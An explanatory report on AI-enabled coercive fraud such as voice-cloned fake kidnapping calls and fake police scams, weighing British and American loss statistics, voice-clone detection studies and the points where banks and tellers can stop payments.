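# Stopping AI-enabled coercive fraud at the moment victims move money

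## What are these scams, and where can a payment be stopped?

An authorised push payment (APP) scam is a fraud in which criminals manipulate someone into sending them money. The victim makes the payment through a banking app or at a branch, and the bank carries out what looks like an ordinary instruction. In unauthorised fraud, someone else makes the payment, for instance with a stolen card, and the account holder may not know about it until later. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for the country's banks, puts British losses in 2025 at £703.4 million for unauthorised fraud, down 5% in a year, and £576.4 million for APP scams, up 19%. The banks supply the data. The term "authorised" also covers some payments outside APP scams. Firms treat a payment as authorised when the victim uses a debit or credit card to pay a fraudster, as MoneyAge reported in *31,300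 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*.

Coercive fraud works through fear or threat, whereas most APP scams promise the victim something, such as a cheap phone or a return on an investment. Its methods are mostly old, but AI has made the fake material criminals use more convincing, especially through voice cloning, in which a model uses a recording of a person to produce speech in that person's voice. The criminal usually still needs the victim to move the money, which takes time, sometimes hours. An intervention point is any step between the first contact and the loss where someone or something can stop the fraud.

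### The main forms

In the relative-in-trouble call, the caller pretends to be a child or grandchild who has been in an accident or been arrested and needs money today. Sometimes someone posing as a lawyer takes over the call. The caller often begs the victim not to tell the rest of the family.

In a fake kidnapping, the caller falsely claims to be holding a relative and demands a ransom. The FBI warns in *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) that some callers alter photos from social media to use as proof of life. On close inspection, these photos often contain mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo.

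Fake police officers tell their targets that they are under suspicion. In the version known in India as "digital arrest", the caller holds the victim in supposed custody on a video call until the victim pays. UK Finance describes another version, in which the "officer" recruits the victim into an undercover operation against fraud at a bank branch. This makes the teller a suspect in the victim's eyes.

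In a "safe account" scam, a caller poses as the victim's bank and says that criminals have got into the account, so the savings must move at once to a safe one, which the caller controls. UK Finance counts these scams together with fake police calls. It recorded 6,016 cases in 2025, with losses of £55.5 million, down from £137.3 million in 2021.

Sexual blackmail starts with intimate images, which the victim has often sent to a stranger with a false profile. The criminal then threatens to show the images to the victim's friends and family. By that point the criminal doesn't need to impersonate anyone, and the threat may be real.

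Some definitions of a scam exclude blackmail. Britain's earlier, voluntary repayment code covered customers who had been deceived about whom they were paying or whether the purpose was legitimate. In *DRN-5116632*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, found that a blackmailed man met neither test because he had paid the people he meant to pay, for the reason he thought he was paying. The ombudsman reached the same result in *DRN-5597794*, about a customer of the app-based bank Monzo. Mandatory repayment rules replaced the code in October 2024. In *DRN-5719744*, the ombudsman found that these rules didn't cover an £800 payment made under threat of violence either, because it was extortion, though he also doubted parts of the customer's story.

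None of these rulings settles whether the current rules cover a fake kidnapping. The rules cover a payment that does not serve the purpose the customer intended, and a parent could argue that a ransom for a daughter who was never kidnapped fits that description. A bank could reply that a ransom, like a blackmail payment, never had a legitimate purpose. The ombudsman's decision in the Monzo case rested partly on that reasoning.

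UK Finance sorts authorised push payment (APP) scams into eight types, with none for blackmail, kidnapping or a relative in trouble. The nearest proxy for coercive fraud, a rough one, is the two categories for impersonating police, banks and other organisations. Together they accounted for £92.4 million of losses in 2025, or 16% of the APP total, and 10% of cases. American definitions are broader, so British and American totals measure different things. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model and Definitions* counts any "deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain" as a scam. Its companion guide, *About the ScamClassifier Model*, has a separate type for people posing as relatives or friends, and it includes cases where the criminal tricks the victim into giving access to the account.

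### One call, from first ring to cash-out

In an invented case, Helen, who is 67 and lives in Leeds, answers her phone at ten on a weekday morning. The screen shows the name of her daughter, Anna. Helen hears Anna crying and saying sorry, and then a man says he is holding Anna and wants £8,000. Much of what follows resembles a real call from May 2026. Deborah Del Mastro described that call in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her testimony to the US Senate Aging Committee's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026).

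While the call is connecting, only the phone carriers can stop it. They can see the number it appears to come from and the network that passed it on, but they can't know what the caller will say. Helen has even less information. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation has warned that a faked number can bring up the name of a saved contact, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026).

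Next the man has to keep Helen on the line, because a call to Anna would probably end the scam. He tells her not to hang up or speak to anyone else. Del Mastro's caller kept this up for five and a half hours. Her ordeal ended when she finally rang her daughter, who answered from work. The FBI advises people to try to reach the relative before they consider paying, and to agree in advance on a code word or phrase that proves who is calling.

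Others could also step in here. Helen's husband can see her face and hear her side of the conversation. Del Mastro mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to her husband and left the house, and he had no idea where she was going. If Helen allows it, software on her phone could listen for the pattern of a scam. Her carrier can see that she is on a call and how long it has lasted, which would be useful to her bank. UK Finance mentions a scheme, Scams Signal, that passes real-time signals from mobile networks to banks.

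A cloned voice has its direct effect at this step, because it defeats a check that Helen makes by ear. Nobody who handles the payment later hears the voice, so a teller or a bank's software has the same facts whether the sobbing came from a clone or an actress. The clone may still affect those later steps indirectly, since a mother who is sure she heard her daughter will probably argue harder with anyone who tries to stop her.

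Suppose Helen then withdraws £3,000 in cash at her branch and sends the other £5,000 from her banking app. The teller sees an anxious customer with a phone in her hand who rarely withdraws this much. He can ask questions, stall, or ring the police, though he does not know what the caller has told her to answer. The bank's software cannot see her, but it can compare the amount and the new payee with years of her habits. It can run a payee-name check, which compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. It can also show her a warning, hold the payment or refuse it.

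Smaller payments may give the software very little to detect. The Monzo customer made four fairly small payments to two new payees over two days, and the ombudsman did not find that obviously alarming. He added that a written warning would almost certainly have contained nothing about blackmail.

If the man sends Helen to a shop to wire cash or buy gift cards, the last person who can help is a clerk who has never met her and knows nothing about her finances. Del Mastro and her husband went from counter to counter under orders to keep silent, and sent about $5,400 in all. One shop could not send a $500 transfer, for reasons she does not give, but the next shop could.

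Helen's £5,000 arrives in a mule account, one used to receive and pass on stolen money. The receiving bank doesn't know what happened to her that morning, but unlike her own bank, it can see how old the account is, what normally goes through it, and whether other strangers have been paying in. Since October 2024, British rules have made the receiving bank liable for half of any loss that qualifies for repayment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that firms had since improved their monitoring of incoming payments, partly because of this liability.

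The last step is the onward transfer, perhaps to a second-generation mule (an account that receives money from another mule and never from the victim), and from there into cash, into cryptocurrency or abroad. Each bank sees only its own link in the chain. Banks can trace linked accounts and freeze what is left in them, but fewer firms reported new controls at this step than at the earlier ones. In the first year of the new rules, the sending banks recovered 16% of the value of repayable claims and got some money back in 28% of them. Transfers paid out in cash leave even less time to act. Del Mastro's were ready for collection within minutes.

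### Where British victims pay

UK Finance's members record the channel through which each victim sent the money. The shares and averages below follow from their 2025 counts.

| Channel | Payments | Losses | Share of losses | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile banking | 410,417 | £301.8m | 52% | £735 |
| Internet banking | 100,083 | £218.5m | 38% | £2,183 |
| Branch | 5,289 | £35.8m | 6% | £6,769 |
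| Telephone banking | 3,644 | £20.3m | 4% | £5,571 |
| All channels | 519,433 | £576.4m | 100% | £1,110 |

In 2020 mobile banking accounted for 23% of losses and branches for 10%. By 2025 less than a tenth of the money went through the two channels where a bank employee normally deals with the customer. Only software, or a person it alerts, can stop the rest of the payments. Branches still matter more than their 6% share suggests, because the average payment there is nine times the average on a phone.

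The low branch figure is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that tellers stop most of the scam payments they see, or just that few people visit branches any more. UK Finance doesn't split the channels by type of scam either, so we can't tell whether victims of coercive fraud pay through the same channels as people who buy phones that never arrive.

Bank transfers are also only one payment rail, or system that carries money. The table would not include Helen's £3,000 in cash, anything Del Mastro sent, or the £3,510 that a blackmailed student paid by debit card through a money-transfer app (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6040569*).

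### How to read the evidence

Much of the evidence about interventions consists of prevented losses, meaning money that an organisation says would have been lost without its efforts. UK Finance reports that its members prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. It gives no such total for APP scams. The 70p is the prevented sum divided by the prevented and lost sums together. This measures how much the banks blocked, which equals money saved only if every blocked payment would otherwise have succeeded and no criminal then got the money some other way. If a bank turns Helen away and she pays at a shop counter two hours later, the bank can still count her money as a prevented loss. These totals can also vary widely from year to year. A police unit funded by the banks reported savings of £64.9 million in 2024 and £273 million in 2025, which might reflect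 a far better year or a couple of big cases.

A control group is much better. A bank could show a new warning to a random half of the customers who make risky payments, and compare what the two halves lose. Where that is impossible, researchers compare results with an earlier period. Frontier Economics had to compare the first year of the repayment rules with 2023, because the rules applied to every firm at once, which left no control group. It also found that the firms with the worst fraud rates beforehand had improved the most. This makes it more plausible that the rules had an effect, but does not show how large that effect was.

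Even a real fall in fraud may only be displacement, meaning that the fraud has moved to another payment rail, channel or type of victim. Frontier Economics estimated that APP scams over the UK's main instant-payment system fell by £73 million a year. Losses on international transfers, which the rules do not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics could not say how much of that rise the rules had caused, but if they caused all of it, it would cancel out more than half of the gain. A bank that measures only its own transfers, or a shop that counts only its own gift cards, will therefore tend to overstate how much fraud it has prevented.

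A channel's share of cases can differ widely from its share of losses. In 2025, 66% of British APP cases began online but made up only 32% of losses, while calls and texts accounted for 17% of cases and 28% of losses. An intervention that stops thousands of low-value purchase scams could therefore cut the number of cases substantially but barely reduce losses. The share of losses from calls and texts appears to have fallen sharply from 45% in 2022, but some of that drop may be due to missing labels, since the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same period.

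Scam statistics also depend on how each scam is dated. UK Finance assigns a scam to the year in which the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics assigns it to the month in which the victim paid. This is largely why the two published opposite trends in 2026. The difference matters most for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report. A victim of coercive fraud like Helen will know by the evening that she was scammed, so the two methods should give closer results for this type of fraud.

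All these counts rely on what victims report. In a January 2025 survey cited by Frontier Economics, only half of APP scam victims had sought their money back. *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (Winters, 2026) put reported US losses to online scams at $21 billion in 2025 and the true cost at 7 to 25 times that. Winters works for a consumer advocacy group, and a range that wide is closer to a guess than a measurement. Underreporting is probably worst among blackmail victims, who have an extra reason to keep quiet.

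## What does voice cloning change, and how often is it used?

The man who rang Helen needed her daughter's voice for only a few seconds before he took over the call. Criminals used to have an accomplice who could cry convincingly play this part, and many probably still do. Cloning lets them imitate a particular person saying whatever they like, for a few dollars. How much this matters for stopping the payment depends on how often criminals use cloning and which controls relied on the sound of a voice.

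### How software copies a voice

A typical cloning system has two parts (Xavier, 2025, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*). An encoder turns a sample of someone's speech into numbers that capture the voice's tone, accent and rhythm. A decoder takes those numbers and new text, and generates audio of the same voice reading the text. The developer has already trained the model on other speakers, so the criminal only has to upload a clip and type a sentence.

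By 2023, a voice could be cloned from a sample of a few seconds to a few minutes, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), and cheap commercial services were already selling the technique. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from just two recordings each, using an ElevenLabs tool that cost as little as $5 a month. In January 2024, a magician used the same company's platform to fake a phone message from President Biden to New Hampshire voters, for a fee of $150.

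Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. *When voices can be cloned* defines it as changing the timbre of a recording while keeping the words. Researchers were working on it decades before the term "deepfake" appeared. In live conversion, the software processes short slices of the caller's speech as he talks, so if Helen asks Anna where she is, the caller can answer in Anna's voice. His sobs and hesitations carry over, so he doesn't have to work out how to produce them from typed text. His choice of words also carries over, and perhaps some of his accent. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments with cloned voices in which a difference in accent affected whether listeners thought they were hearing one person or two.

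Many of these scams don't need live voice conversion. A short recording is enough, because the "relative" says only a few words before someone posing as a kidnapper or lawyer comes on the line.

### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues ran two experiments with 604 listeners in all. In one, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When the pair was a real voice and its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different speakers with similar voices, so listeners could usually tell real speakers apart.

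The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. This result is less relevant to Helen, because she is probably wondering whether the voice is Anna's, not whether it is synthetic, and the clones were most convincing when people judged whose voice they were hearing.

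Listeners also mistook a third of the genuine recordings for AI, which would cause many false alarms in practice. Suppose that one in every 100 urgent calls apparently from a relative used a clone, which is probably far too high. Out of 10,000 such calls, people with these error rates would flag 61 of the 100 clones and about 3,200 of the 9,900 real calls, so only about 2% of the calls they flagged would be clones. Parents would be much slower to suspect their own children, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more clones.

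Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people told real speech from artificial speech 70% to 80% of the time. Those studies used weaker voice generators, so the lower scores here may reflect better technology, though the designs also differed. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that clones did not sound more human than real people overall, but listeners tended to call them human.

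*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could distinguish synthetic speech from human recordings of scam scripts. Twenty-two Americans listened to 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the opening of a call from a fake bank, tax office, lottery or game show. Two men had recorded half of the clips, some calmly and some urgently, and a commercial speech generator had produced the other half from the same scripts. Listeners correctly identified whether a clip was human or synthetic 37.5% of the time.

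It is misleading for Bhatti and colleagues to call this worse than chance, because they counted every "unsure" answer as a mistake, which makes 50% the wrong benchmark. Their better evidence is that listeners' ability to tell AI voices from human ones, measured separately from any general lean towards one answer, was about zero. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones, and nearly half of the listeners were "very confident" at least five times. The study was tiny and used generic voices, so it doesn't show how often a clone would pass for a relative.

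People struggle to detect cloned voices partly because they listen for the wrong cues. Bhatti's listeners took an "um", a pause or a breath as a sign of a human being, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions of each script. In the other study, listeners often relied on background noise, which did not help. Training may not fix this quickly. Listeners in the scam-script study who had taken a security-awareness course averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, against 6.0 for the whole group. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

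In most respects, Helen has a harder task than these volunteers. They were calm, knew they had to judge voices, and heard clean recordings. She is terrified, her phone displays Anna's name, and an ordinary phone line removes much of the detail in a voice. Even forensic experts struggle with short recordings, background noise and poor transmission, according to *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*. A crying voice is also hard to compare with the way Anna normally talks. The clones in the larger study are at least a year and a half old, so current ones are probably harder to spot.

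On the other hand, Helen has known Anna's voice for decades, while the volunteers were judging strangers. Neither study tested people on their own relatives' voices, which would be the most useful test. Helen can also question the caller. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, and they suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

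A kidnapper also doesn't have to let the hostage chat. When a scam does require conversation, software can increasingly provide it. Bhatti and colleagues cite ViKing, an experimental system that connects a language model to a speech generator and a phone line. In controlled tests, it persuaded people to give away sensitive information.

### How often do criminals use it?

To confirm that a caller used a cloned voice, investigators need evidence such as a recording of the call, the criminal's computer or a confession. Most victims can provide none of these, so the available counts are based mainly on what victims believe happened.

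The best-known figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. The shares below are calculated from the report's counts.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share | Losses where AI was mentioned |
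|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9m |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m |

The FBI gives losses of just over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which a voice clone imitates a loved one in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the $893 million total for AI-enabled scams and 0.02% of all reported losses. News reports led with the $893 million, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) listed voice clones among the tools behind it. Investment scams made up 71% of that total, and in those AI mostly means chatbots, fake profiles and videos of celebrities. Investment scams also top the US Federal Trade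 Commission's figures, at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

The $5 million figure is probably too low. Victims who don't suspect a clone won't mention one, and the FBI says many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved. IC3 also collects reports of internet crime, so it may miss victims who hand cash to a courier after a phone call and go to their local police instead. But even if victims reported only $1 of every $25 they lost, the extreme end of the range Winters gave the Senate, the true figure would be about $125 million, which is small compared with total American fraud losses.

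Other errors may inflate the count. A mother who is certain she heard her daughter may now conclude that the caller used a clone, when twenty years ago she would have blamed her own panic. The AI label also covers complaints containing "AI-related information", which might include a bogus investment in an AI company. Because the FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, we can't tell whether the problem is growing.

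Security companies and consultancies publish much more dramatic numbers, several of which Xavier repeats. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, reported a tenfold rise in the deepfakes it detected between 2022 and 2023. Xavier acknowledges that better detection accounts for part of the rise. A survey by McAfee, which sells security software, found that 70% of people doubted they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. That measures people's confidence, not how often they receive such calls. The consultancy Gartner predicted that half of all phishing attacks would use deepfakes or synthetic voices by 2025. In the FBI's data for that year, 803 of 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints (0.4%) mentioned AI of any kind. Victims surely fail to notice some uses of AI, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between Gartner's prediction and the FBI's data.

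Individual cases show that voice fraud can succeed in stealing large sums. Xavier describes a British subsidiary that sent €220,000 to criminals in 2019 after a call in the voice of its German parent's chief executive, and a bank manager who approved a $35 million transfer a year later because he thought he recognised a client's voice. Both victims had the authority to move large amounts of company money, and we can't tell from their cases how many ordinary families get such calls.

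### Fake police in Britain and Japan

If voice cloning were driving up impersonation losses generally, the increase should show up in national statistics. Britain and Japan both publish figures on callers who pose as police, and those figures have moved in opposite directions.

Britain's figures also include callers posing as the victim's bank. The averages below follow from the losses and cases that UK Finance published.

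| Year | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £90.9m | 21,177 | £4,292 |
| 2021 | £137.3m | 29,406 | £4,669 |
| 2022 | £109.8m | 16,948 | £6,479 |
| 2023 | £78.9m | 10,594 | £7,448 |
| 2024 | £67.9m | 7,789 | £8,717 |
| 2025 | £55.5m | 6,016 | £9,225 |

Losses fell by 60% and cases by 80% between 2021 and 2025, while voice cloning became cheap and good. UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and warnings shown during payment are the likely cause, though it offers no test of this. Some of the fraud may also have moved elsewhere, since the series covers only bank transfers and not cash collected from victims' doorsteps.

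The average loss per case has roughly doubled. It rose fastest between 2021 and 2022, before the 2023 advances in voice cloning, which weakens the case that cloning raised losses by making callers more convincing. A simpler explanation is that banks and better-informed customers now stop more of the small, clumsy attempts, so the remaining cases are fewer and involve larger losses.

In Japan, scams in which callers pose as police more than doubled in 2025 to 11,014 cases, with losses of ¥100.5 billion, according to *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*, which draws on National Police Agency data. These scams made up 40% of cases in the category Japan calls specialised fraud, and 71% of the money lost. The callers typically said criminals were using the victim's bank account, or someone had taken out illegal mobile phone contracts in the victim's name. People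 in their thirties were the largest group of victims, with 2,239 cases, while people in their seventies lost the most money, at ¥27.4 billion.

Criminals in Britain and Japan could buy much the same technology, so cloning alone can't explain why losses fell in Britain and rose sharply in Japan. The comparison can't rule out some effect, though, because without cloning British losses might have fallen further and Japanese losses might have risen less. Neither country's figures record whether the caller's voice was cloned.

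A more basic limitation is that these two series might not change at all even if criminals started cloning the voices of ten times as many sons and daughters. Helen has never met the officer who claims to be investigating her account, so she has no memory of his voice to compare with what she hears, and any confident stranger can pose as him. AI might still help the caller in other ways, such as by generating a local accent or making thousands of calls at once, but neither requires a copy of a particular person's voice.

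American data support the view that scammers posing as officials can succeed without voice cloning. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 4,521 in 2024 to 8,628 in 2025, and losses rose from $208 million to $413 million. Yet across all ages, fewer than 1% of government impersonation complaints in 2025 mentioned AI.

In the British statistics, an effect of voice cloning would be more likely to show up in "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as a company's boss, since employees often know the boss's voice. Losses from CEO fraud also fell, from £12.7 million in 2021 to £5.6 million in 2025, when there were only 197 cases. But UK Finance describes it as mainly an email fraud, so it is not a clean test either. The British data have no category for calls from a supposed relative, where a cloned voice ought to help fraudsters most.

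So there is little evidence that voice cloning has driven up national losses, but the data are too poor to rule out that it has contributed or to estimate by how much.

### Which controls depend on the voice?

How much voice cloning weakens a control depends on what the control checks. Cloning directly weakens any control that relies on someone recognising a voice, such as a parent recognising their child or a finance clerk checking an instruction by listening for the boss's accent. A verification phrase relies on a secret, and a call back to a known number relies on a separate line, so a good imitation doesn't defeat either by itself. Software that tries to detect synthetic speech during a call has to improve as the clones do.

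Some banks also identify customers by voice, and in 2023 *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* cited reports that clones could fool these systems. UK Finance still considers voice software effective against criminals who break into accounts by phone. Losses to that kind of fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to £7.9 million, although telephone banking is also in decline. Whether clones can fool the software hardly matters for coercive fraud, because if the caller orders Helen to ring her bank, she will pass the check with her own voice.

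Most payment controls don't involve a voice. They check details such as whether the payee is new and how old the receiving account is. As in Helen's case, these details are the same whether the caller used a cloned voice or an accomplice.

However, losses can rise even when a control works as well as before. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, 20 people believe the caller and try to pay, and the bank stops half of them. Ten people lose money. If cloning doubles the number of believers to 40 and the bank still stops half, 20 people lose money. If the clone also makes victims harder to stop, so that the bank stops only 40% of them, 24 people lose money. In this invented example, 10 of the 14 additional victims come from more people believing the call, and 4 from the bank stopping a smaller share of them.

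The second effect depends on who makes the final decision. A warning on Helen's screen leaves the decision to her, and if she is certain that she heard Anna, she may dismiss it. A teller's questions have the same weakness, because Helen can lie. A bank can refuse the payment or hold it until the next day without persuading her, though a convincing clone might still make her try harder to pay some other way.

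The size of this effect is unknown. Barrington's listeners judged identity and Bhatti's judged authenticity, but neither group had to decide whether to send money or listen to someone urging them not to. The effect may be small, because most people who reach the point of paying a ransom already believe the call, with or without a clone, and may already be so afraid that a better imitation would hardly make them harder to dissuade.

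Cloning might even help the people who try to intervene. A teller can now tell Helen that software can copy a voice from a short clip, so she can accept that she heard Anna's voice and still doubt that Anna was on the phone. Twenty years ago, he would have had to persuade her that she had mistaken someone else's voice for her daughter's.

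## Why do victims resist people who try to stop them?

Helen has good reason not to let the teller explain that voices can be copied. She believes a man is holding her daughter and will hurt her if anyone finds out. If that were true, lying to the teller would be sensible. Many victims who refuse help are reasoning fairly well from a false belief, and callers work hard to keep anyone the victim might meet before paying from correcting it.

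### How callers prepare victims for questions

Two former scammers have described how they did this. Jayesh and Pawan worked at a call centre near Mumbai, posing as officials of the IRS, the US tax authority. Honick, DeLiema and colleagues (2021) interviewed both men for *Exposed to Scams*, along with 17 people whom scammers had targeted. The men's employer left about 50,000 recorded threats a day on American phones. The men said that at least three-quarters of the people who rang back just swore at them. Most of the others sounded panicked, and the men sent them to a nearby shop to pay their supposed tax debt with iTunes gift cards.

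Scammers posing as IRS investigators told targets to stay on the phone while they paid for gift cards, so that shop staff would have little chance to step in. If anyone asked about the cards, the target was to smile and say they were presents for the family. The scammers told targets who wanted to consult a friend that discussing the case would put it in the public records. When some targets objected that the IRS never phones taxpayers, the callers replied that they were from its investigation department, which they said had the authority to call.

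A worried clerk is therefore likely to ask a question that the caller has already given the victim an answer to. Jackie, a 19-year-old student in the same study, went to a drugstore with a fake tax official on the phone. The cashier sensed something was wrong and asked if everything was all right. Jackie said she was just chatting with a friend. The cashier did well to ask, but the man threatening to have Jackie arrested would have heard her tell the truth.

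Keeping the victim on the phone also gives her no quiet time to think. If a scammer posing as a detective has already made her suspect the bank's staff, a teller's attempt to block the withdrawal seems to confirm her suspicion.

Some victims have doubts but can't say so aloud. In *Tampa small business owner nearly lost $15K to sophisticated 'cash bag scam'*, Adam Walser reports on Moses Harmon, who runs a landscaping company. Harmon received a text that appeared to be from his bank, Wells Fargo, about a $2,874.87 purchase he hadn't made. Minutes after he replied, a caller read out several of his real transactions, including his mortgage payment, and said that someone at the bank was trying to steal his money. Harmon was "100% sure" he was talking to Wells Fargo.

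The next morning the caller told Harmon to withdraw $15,000, say it was for a renovation, and bring it out to the car park. Harmon also had to keep his phone on so the caller could hear everything, which he thought was the biggest red flag. When the teller gave him a withdrawal slip, he wrote "I think I'm being scammed" on the back. She fetched the manager, who told him to hang up.

Harmon was already suspicious by then, so nobody at the branch had to persuade him. He needed a silent way to ask for help and happened to find one. Tellers could deliberately offer customers one by passing them a written question, though we can't tell from one case how many would answer honestly. The scam also ran overnight, so not every caller relies on constantly rushing the victim.

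### Fear, hurry and obedience

In interviews, victims often say they could hardly think during the scam. AARP and the University of Minnesota interviewed 35 people about gift card scams, and some who had paid criminals recalled fear, panic and a loss of reasoning. *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams* (DeLiema, 2023), which draws on interviews with 27 people, describes "dissociative states", in which people felt detached from their own thoughts or feelings. But people gave these accounts after learning that they had been fooled, and many blamed themselves. The interviews also don't show how many equally frightened people hung up.

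Experiments avoid some of these problems, but researchers can't ethically make volunteers believe that someone has kidnapped their children. One Stanford experiment used excitement and anger instead, with 71 adults aged 65 to 85 and 68 aged 30 to 40, according to Stanford News in *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions like anger, excitement*. Volunteers in a heightened emotional state said they were more willing to buy misleadingly advertised items, but that is a very different decision from paying a ransom for a child.

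Strong emotion may also make it harder for people to recall earlier warnings during a scam. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written for the US Federal Trade Commission by a committee of officials, academics and company staff, cites experimental evidence of this effect. Helen may have read about fake kidnappings last month but not think of it until the evening.

The evidence on time pressure is closer to coercive fraud. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility to online fraud* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025), people judged whether written scenarios were legitimate, with or without time pressure. Some of the fraudulent scenarios promised a gain and others threatened a loss. Time pressure made people more susceptible to the threats but had no significant effect on their response to the promises. The researchers suggest that people notice even in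 a rush that an offer of easy money is suspicious, but need longer to assess a threatened loss. The study used only four fraudulent scenarios of each kind, and the participants had nothing at stake. If the result holds in real life, slowing the victim down should help more with a fake arrest than with a fake prize, at least if the caller isn't still talking to her during the delay.

The evidence is mixed on whether obedience to authority explains why fake police and tax calls work. Honick's team suspected that people who feel bound to comply with officials were easier to scam. One interviewee, Jackie, feared that she had done something wrong and that the IRS could arrest her. Another, Lauren, often got similar calls and hung up, because she knew the IRS doesn't call people to threaten arrest and that "there's always a process".

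DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a later report, also called *Exposed to Scams*. They surveyed 3,087 American adults online, of whom 19% said they had lost money to a scam in the previous year. They found no link between losing money and attitudes to authority, but they did find one with the belief that one person's gain in wealth is another's loss. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, 21% of the quarter who held this belief most strongly had been scammed, compared with 14% of the quarter who held it least. The gap was the same between those who believed most and least strongly that the world is unfair, though being scammed might well make someone think that.

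This survey result weakens the idea that banks could pick out likely victims by how deferential they are. It is much weaker evidence about what happens during a call, because the survey combined government impostor scams with lottery, romance and investment scams, where obedience hardly matters. It also measured general attitudes, and someone who usually distrusts officials might still obey one who says a patrol car is on its way.

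### Comparing people who paid with people who didn't

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of scam victims with people who got away. It is the first report in its series, and the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body, produced it with Stanford and the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The researchers emailed more than 90,000 people who had reported scams to the Bureau, and 1,408 gave usable answers, a response rate of under 2%. Respondents were 56 years old on average, and 73% had a college degree. Of the respondents, 47% had never engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money.

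Among those who engaged, people who lost money agreed more strongly that they had felt intimidated and under time pressure, and that the scammer had seemed official. They may have remembered the scammer as more impressive because they had paid him. People who had someone to talk to were less likely to lose money. Of respondents who had already heard of the scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the rest.

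The survey is often cited for its figures on intervention. Of those who engaged, 20% said an organisation, such as a bank or a wire-transfer company, had stepped in or tried to, and 51% of that group avoided losing money. The researchers called this promising, and AARP (2022) later repeated "more than half" as a reason for shops to warn customers.

The figure is much weaker than it sounds, because 57% of everyone who engaged avoided a loss (30 out of every 53). The published percentages imply that about 58% of people who reported no intervention kept their money, slightly more than among those who got help. The help may still have worked, because organisations tend to step in when someone is about to pay, and by then many of the sceptical people have already dropped out. Intervention saved half of those who got help if all of them would otherwise have paid, but almost nobody if half would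 have backed out anyway. The survey doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

It also includes very few victims of coercive fraud. Of the 200 people who reported a fake tax call, 15% engaged and 3%, about six people, lost money. Nearly half of the 157 who reported online purchase scams lost money. The 51% therefore mostly describes people who were trying to buy something, get a job or fix a computer, and who were probably easier to persuade than Helen.

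### False threats and false officials

Helen needs proof that Anna is safe, and a call to Anna would probably provide it. The teller can ask for Anna's number and ring it from another phone while Helen's caller is still talking, without first convincing Helen that voice cloning exists or even that this is a scam. If Anna doesn't pick up, Helen will probably be more frightened, so the teller would also need to try Anna's workplace, a friend or the police.

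In Harmon's case, no relative could settle the matter by answering the phone. Someone had to convince him that the official was a fake, and the caller had already accused the bank's own staff. General advice, such as telling a customer that the IRS never phones people, may not be enough, because Jayesh and Pawan had a reply to that objection. A call to the police or the bank, on a number the customer finds himself, is harder for the scammer to explain away. Details of other cases may also help. The manager told Harmon that another customer had lost $10,000 in a similar scam a few days earlier. A teller who can describe the caller's instructions before the customer mentions them gives the customer a reason to believe the warning without having to trust the bank.

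### When the threat is real

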